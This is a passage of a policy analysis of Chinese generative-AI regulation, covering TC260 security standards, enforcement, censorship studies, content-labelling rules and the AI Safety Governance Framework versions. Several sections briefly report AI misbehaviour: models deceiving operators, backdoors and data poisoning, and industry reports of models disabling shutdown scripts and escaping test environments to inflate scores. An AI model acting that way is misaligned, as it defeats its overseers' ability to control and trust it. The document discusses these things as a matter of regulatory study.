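Some of the numbers have formally lost status in the 2025 standard. TC260-003 made its list of risks normative, whereas the Chinese original of the new standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks both appendices as informative. The only numbers in the main text are the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass mark for content. This probably changes little in practice, because officials still need numbers to test against and the appendix supplies them.

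The rule on foundation models, which barred unfiled models from public services, was potentially the most disruptive part of TC260-003. Geopolitechs called it "a big deal" in 2024 because many Chinese start-ups were building on Llama 2, an American model with freely available weights. TC260 had already removed the rule from the draft national standard of May 2024, which CSET also translated. A start-up that builds on an unfiled model no longer breaks this requirement, but it loses access to the lighter registration procedure, so it still has an incentive to choose a filed Chinese model.

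The same draft dropped the ban on blocked information, possibly because Chinese developers need foreign data to compete. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 9to5Mac, the government wants their models to benefit from websites that people in China cannot open, and leaves the companies to censor the material. The 5 percent limit and the duty to filter still apply to such data.

Two companion standards give more detail on annotation (GB/T 45674) and training data (GB/T 45652). The training data standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), repeats the limits of 5, 96 and 98 percent. It also requires at least two sources for each type of data, each supplying at least 1 percent of the total. If a company trains on text from another AI system, it must record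 the provider and version and check for invented facts. The standard recommends but does not require looking for poisoned data, which attackers plant to manipulate a model, and checking fine-tuning data against human values.

### Do regulators enforce the tests?

CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. There is evidence, however, that they can enforce the rules on political content. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes specialised CAC teams that audited models, focusing strongly on whether they answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. The Journal also reports that the tests are demanding enough that agencies have emerged to help companies prepare.

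Regulators have also intervened after launch. During a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Other companies, including 360, improved their filters for political and pornographic content. These examples come from the CAC's own publicity, so they are better evidence of its priorities than of how many companies comply.

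There is much less evidence of enforcement on annotation, copyright or backdoors. Officials can quickly ask a chatbot a thousand questions, but they can't easily inspect a tenth of a large model's training data, so they depend mostly on the company's records. The standard also requires a new in-house assessment after an important update, but it sets no threshold for "important", and a company that releases a new version every few weeks has a reason to treat most of them as minor. CSET's doubt seems well founded for these requirements.

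Regulators may not want maximum strictness. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, cites people familiar with the government's thinking who say it fears that too much regulation would leave China behind the United States. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that regulators also tolerate some bad chatbot answers because each reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. That would help explain why TC260 accepts a failure rate of up to 10 percent on content.

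### What studies have found in Chinese models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

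The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Training data plays some part. A Nature study reported by Fortune (2026) found that Chinese state media is also in the training data of American models and can influence their answers about China. But Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and American models.

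These results are consistent with an effect of Chinese regulation, but they do not measure the effect of TC260's tests. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260-003 existed. The ChatGLM version predated the Interim Measures and refused least, although Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain this. They describe their study as observational and make no causal claim. A better test would compare versions of the same model from before and after filing.

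Pan and Xu chose many questions about protests and dissidents that a company would put in the bank of questions to refuse, so DeepSeek's refusal rate of 36 percent doesn't prove that it would fail the 5 percent limit. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. This refusal is more telling, because the bank of questions a model must answer is supposed to detect refusals of this kind.

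### Weapons and loss of control

Framework 1.0 appeared six months after TC260-003, and the two overlap on ordinary problems with generative AI. The Framework warns about illegal content in training data, incompetent annotators, biased models and harmful output. TC260-003 had already set specific requirements for all of these. The Framework's passage on preventing discrimination names the same eight grounds, in the same order, as the list of tested risks in TC260-003. A company learns more about these problems from the tests than from the Framework.

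The Framework goes further on weapons and on AI that escapes human control. In Chapter 4 of TC260-003, TC260 had told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This clause never had a test, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could pass without acting on it. The May 2024 draft of the national standard omitted the clause, four months before TC260 warned of similar dangers in the Framework. The final standard omits it too.

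A regulator could argue that the 31 risks cover weapons indirectly, since instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or as other content prohibited by law. But companies don't have to include any questions about weapons in their test banks. The pass mark is also unsuitable for this danger because, although one insulting answer in every hundred may be tolerable, a single accurate answer about a nerve agent could help someone kill many people.

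The data tests have a similar weakness. The Framework would keep sensitive weapons data out of training, while the standards require companies to filter out illegal and unhealthy information. A legitimate scientific paper on how a virus spreads is neither illegal nor unhealthy, so it could pass every filter and still add to a model's dangerous knowledge.

Loss of control is even harder to fit into these tests, which mostly grade single answers. Whether a model would copy itself to another computer depends on what it does over many steps with access to tools. A developer could test this by giving the model such access in a sealed environment and observing it, but neither text requires this. The new backdoor inspections come closest, since they look for hidden behaviour, but a model can deceive its operators even if nobody planted a backdoor.

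## The 2025 labelling rules and how Framework proposals become standards

China turned the Framework's labelling proposal into binding rules faster than any of its other proposals. Measure 5.2 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) proposes using digital certificates to identify AI systems that serve the public. It also calls for standards and regulations on labelling AI output, with explicit and implicit labels from creation through transmission to distribution, so that users can judge where information comes from and whether to believe it.

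Rules matching the second part took effect on 1 September 2025, less than a year after the Framework came out. The CAC, the ministries of industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator issued the Labelling Measures in March 2025. The Measures determine who has to label what, and the accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates GB 45438-2025, suggests that the standard can matter more to compliance staff than the law itself because it is so concrete.

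### What the labels look like

An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. Article 4 of AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires explicit labels from services whose output could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, image generators and music generators. It also has a catch-all for any other service that generates or significantly changes content, so few providers of generative AI can be sure that their services are exempt.

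The table shows the main requirements in GB 45438-2025.

| Content | Form of label | Position | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Legible font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or "AI" in Morse code | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
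| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Letters as for images, shown for at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Letters as for images |
| Chat window or other interface | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Shown continuously |

Written and spoken labels must mention AI and include a word for "generated" or "synthesised". Labels in the middle and at the end of a video are optional, so a ten-minute film can comply with a two-second label at the start, which anyone who starts watching later will miss.

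An implicit label is information in the file's metadata, the descriptive data that software can read but viewers normally don't see. Article 5 requires it in generated files. The standard prescribes a field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name, which holds:

- a value for how certain the AI origin is: 1 for confirmed, 2 for possible, 3 for suspected;
- the name or code of the company that generated the content, and its unique number for that content;
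- the name or code of the platform that distributes the content, and the platform's own number for it;
- two reserved spaces, where the companies can store security information such as a digital signature.

Each file should contain only one such label. The Measures also encourage digital watermarks, but neither text requires them. Watermarks are hidden in the image or sound itself and are harder to remove than metadata.

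### One image, with and without its metadata

Suppose a user asks the Guangzhou start-up's chatbot for a picture of a flooded street, and the chatbot produces an image of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels. The start-up has to put a label such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") at an edge or corner, in letters at least 52 pixels high. In the metadata, it enters the value 1, its own name and a number for the image. It repeats its own details in the platform fields because no platform has distributed the image yet. When the user downloads the file, it must contain both the visible label and the metadata label.

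When the user then posts the picture on a social media platform, Article 6 requires the platform to check the metadata. The platform finds the value 1, clearly marks the image as AI-generated in a notice next to the post, and adds its own name and number to the file. If the picture starts a rumour about a flood, officials can trace it from the post to the start-up, whose records may lead them to the user.

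The user might instead take a screenshot and crop out the label. The screenshot file has no AIGC field, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection software.

| What the platform finds | Notice next to the post | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata showing that the content is AI-generated | AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI content | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
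| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | None |

Article 10 requires the user to declare the image, and the platform has to provide a way to do so. If a dishonest user doesn't declare it, the outcome depends on how good the platform's detector is. The Measures set no minimum accuracy for detection, so a convincing picture can end up in the last row without any failure by the platform.

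Article 10 also prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from offering tools or services for doing so. The word "maliciously" presumably protects people who lose metadata by accident, for instance by taking a screenshot, but it also requires regulators to prove malice. The ban on forgery covers copying an AIGC field into a genuine photograph to discredit it. A digital signature would help platforms detect this, but the standard leaves signatures optional.

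A designer or film studio may have a good reason to want a picture without a visible label. Article 9 lets the start-up supply one on request if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The exception applies only to explicit labels, so the metadata stays in the file. The start-up must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, but if a misleading picture resurfaces a year later, the start-up may have lawfully deleted the record of who asked for it.

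The rules have a bigger gap when people generate images on their own computers with a downloaded model. The duty to label content when it is created applies to companies that offer a service to the public, and in this case there may be no such company. That leaves only the user's declaration and the platform's detector as safeguards.

### Enforcement since September 2025

The Labelling Measures contain no fines of their own; Article 13 refers regulators to existing laws and rules. The Measures also add labelling requirements to two processes that companies already have to go through. App stores must ask developers whether they offer generative AI and, if so, check their labelling materials (Article 7). Companies must supply labelling materials when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment (Article 12).

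Enforcement intensified in 2026, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the drivers. The CAC started a national campaign against AI misuse in April. Its 6 July statement lists poor labelling among the targets of the first phase, along with unfiled models, weak content filters and data poisoning. In that phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and 26,000 accounts. Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its app store.

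The second phase focused on harmful content. By 2 September the authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC also reported stronger labelling by four of China's best-known chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot.

These totals cover all kinds of AI misuse, and labelling may account for a small part of them. The CAC's full statement on the second phase, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven groups of example cases, from fake disaster footage to sexual content on agent platforms, and none of them is about a missing label.

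Some narrower evidence comes from 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), which links to a report of action against 13,421 accounts over false content without AI labels, although the falsehoods were probably as important as the missing labels. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports sanctions against ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. If this is correct, regulators are willing to act against one of China's largest internet companies as well as small ones like the Sichuan company whose mini-program they ordered offline.

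None of these figures measures the share of AI content that carries a label. The CAC counts what it removes and whom it punishes. Both counts can rise because compliance is getting worse or because officials are looking harder. A better measure would be to generate files with the main Chinese services, post them on the main platforms with and without metadata, and count the notices that appear.

Even full compliance with the labelling rules would not stop some viewers from being misled. In an October 2026 Workers' Daily commentary, *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, 张 (2026) describes a wave of accounts showing a poor boy called Xiao Hai, who tearfully told viewers about his hard life. Older people bought goods to help him, and some took a train to visit him. He was AI-generated, and the accounts had labelled him as such. 张 points out that the labels were small, and that some of the intended audience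 didn't notice them or didn't know what "AI-generated" meant. 张 also warns that a label can make a fraud look compliant.

Regulators have responded with stricter labelling and by acting against the deception itself. Since 1 September 2026, producers of AI-generated micro-dramas (series of very short episodes) have had to display a prominent notice in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). The CAC also began a two-month campaign against fake personas in short videos.

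### Did the Framework cause the labelling rules?

The Framework almost certainly didn't cause the 2025 labelling rules, even though TC260 proposed labelling rules in September 2024 and they were in force a year later.

China required labels on AI-generated content before the Framework. Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, requires providers to add labels that do not interfere with use and to keep logs, as Conventus Law explains. Article 17 requires conspicuous labels on content that could confuse the public, and Article 18 prohibits removing either kind. Article 12 of the Interim Measures extended these duties to generative AI services by reference. TC260's August 2023 practice guide on labelling AI-generated content also covered both visible and hidden watermarks, so the idea of two kinds of label is at least a year older than the Framework.

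The CAC also had too little time to write its draft of the Labelling Measures in response to the published Framework. TC260 published the Framework on 9 September 2024, and Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) reported the draft on 14 September, five days later. The CAC must have been preparing the draft while TC260 was finishing the Framework, and measure 5.2 probably describes work that the Framework's drafters knew about.

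Article 1 of the final Measures cites the Cybersecurity Law and the three departmental rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as their basis, and doesn't mention the Framework. In its announcement, reposted by zgm.cn, the CAC described the Measures as refining the labelling requirements in earlier rules. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025) interprets them the same way. The standard cites the Labelling Measures as its basis even though it was issued on 28 February 2025, a week before them, so officials evidently prepared the two texts together.

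The earlier deep synthesis provisions put labelling duties on companies that generate content. In measure 5.2 of the Framework, TC260 proposed a significant addition to those rules by calling for requirements on transmission and distribution as well. The 2025 labelling Measures do this by requiring platforms to check and label what their users post. A close reader of the Framework could have predicted this change, but the draft Measures were published only five days after the Framework.

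The other half of measure 5.2, digital certificates for AI systems, has made less progress. Neither the Measures nor the standard requires them. The nearest equivalent is the optional signature in the metadata, which authenticates a file rather than the system that produced it.

### From a list of risks to a list of standards

Labelling is unusual because the rules were nearly ready. The normal route for most of the Framework's proposals is through technical standards, and TC260 set out a plan for these in its draft AI Safety Standards System V1.0. TC260 sought public comments on the draft from 26 January to 21 February 2025. According to SESEC (2025), an annex to the draft matched standards to the Framework's seven groups of risks.

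| Type of document | Published by January 2025 | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standards | 0 | 1 |
| Recommended national standards | 12 | 6 |
| TC260 technical documents | 1 | 0 |
| Practice guidelines | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

Two thirds of these documents were already out less than five months after the Framework. Since national standards usually take longer than that, most of the 16 must have been in preparation or in use before TC260 wrote the Framework. The plan therefore sorted existing work under the Framework's headings and showed where standards were missing. The one mandatory standard in development was almost certainly GB 45438, which the authorities issued a week after the consultation closed.

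The plan seems to have stalled. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* (2025) ends with the close of the consultation and records no final version. Individual standards have still gone ahead. For example, GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. Each national standard needs its own approval, so TC260 can continue without an adopted master plan.

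The Standardization Administration first approves a standards project and sets a deadline. The drafting organisations then write a draft, collect comments on it and submit it to technical review, after which the authorities publish it as a mandatory or recommended standard. A proposal in the Framework can fail at any of these stages or never reach the first.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0, and the standard on AI agents

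In version 2.0 of the Framework, TC260 added risk grading, a third risk category covering AI's wider effects on society, and a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Both versions remain non-binding.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is mainly about the move from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. It adds a group of risks for agents that have too many permissions, misunderstand their goal, use tools that an attacker has tampered with, or act on corrupted memories. It also has new groups of risks for robots and AI-driven cyberattacks, a section on regulatory sandboxes (supervised spaces for trying out new technology), and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

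TC260 also changed how it treats loss of control. Version 1.0 described it as a future danger and listed it under the ethics of application. Version 3.0 lists, among the inherent risks of models, behaviour that departs from what developers expect, such as obtaining permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers and refusing instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that broke out of test environments and attacked real systems to improve their scores. This description of the problem is much better than version 1.0's, and it gives standard-writers behaviours they could test for.

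The Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) approved a project to draft a binding standard on agents, *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*, on 27 June 2026, eleven weeks before version 3.0. The trade press reported the approval only in late July. The standard is first on a list of 29 mandatory standards, which also covers products such as heated tobacco and electric wheelchairs. TC260 is the technical committee for the project, and the notice names China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre as drafters.

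As with labelling, the same group of institutions produced the binding project and the Framework at about the same time. The Framework appeared too late to have caused the project, but it can still influence the content. The drafters have 18 months, until about the end of 2027, and the notice contains no requirements. Until a draft appears, the appendix on agents is probably the best public indication of what the drafters will consider.

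The 18-month schedule also supports the conclusion that work on the labelling standard, GB 45438, began before Framework 1.0 came out. The authorities issued the standard less than six months after the Framework.

It is unclear how many agents the new standard will cover. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* describes it as filling an international gap in mandatory standards for agents in public services. If the final standard covers only services for the public, it would not apply to an agent that a company uses only for its own research or software development. The filing rules do not apply to such an agent either.
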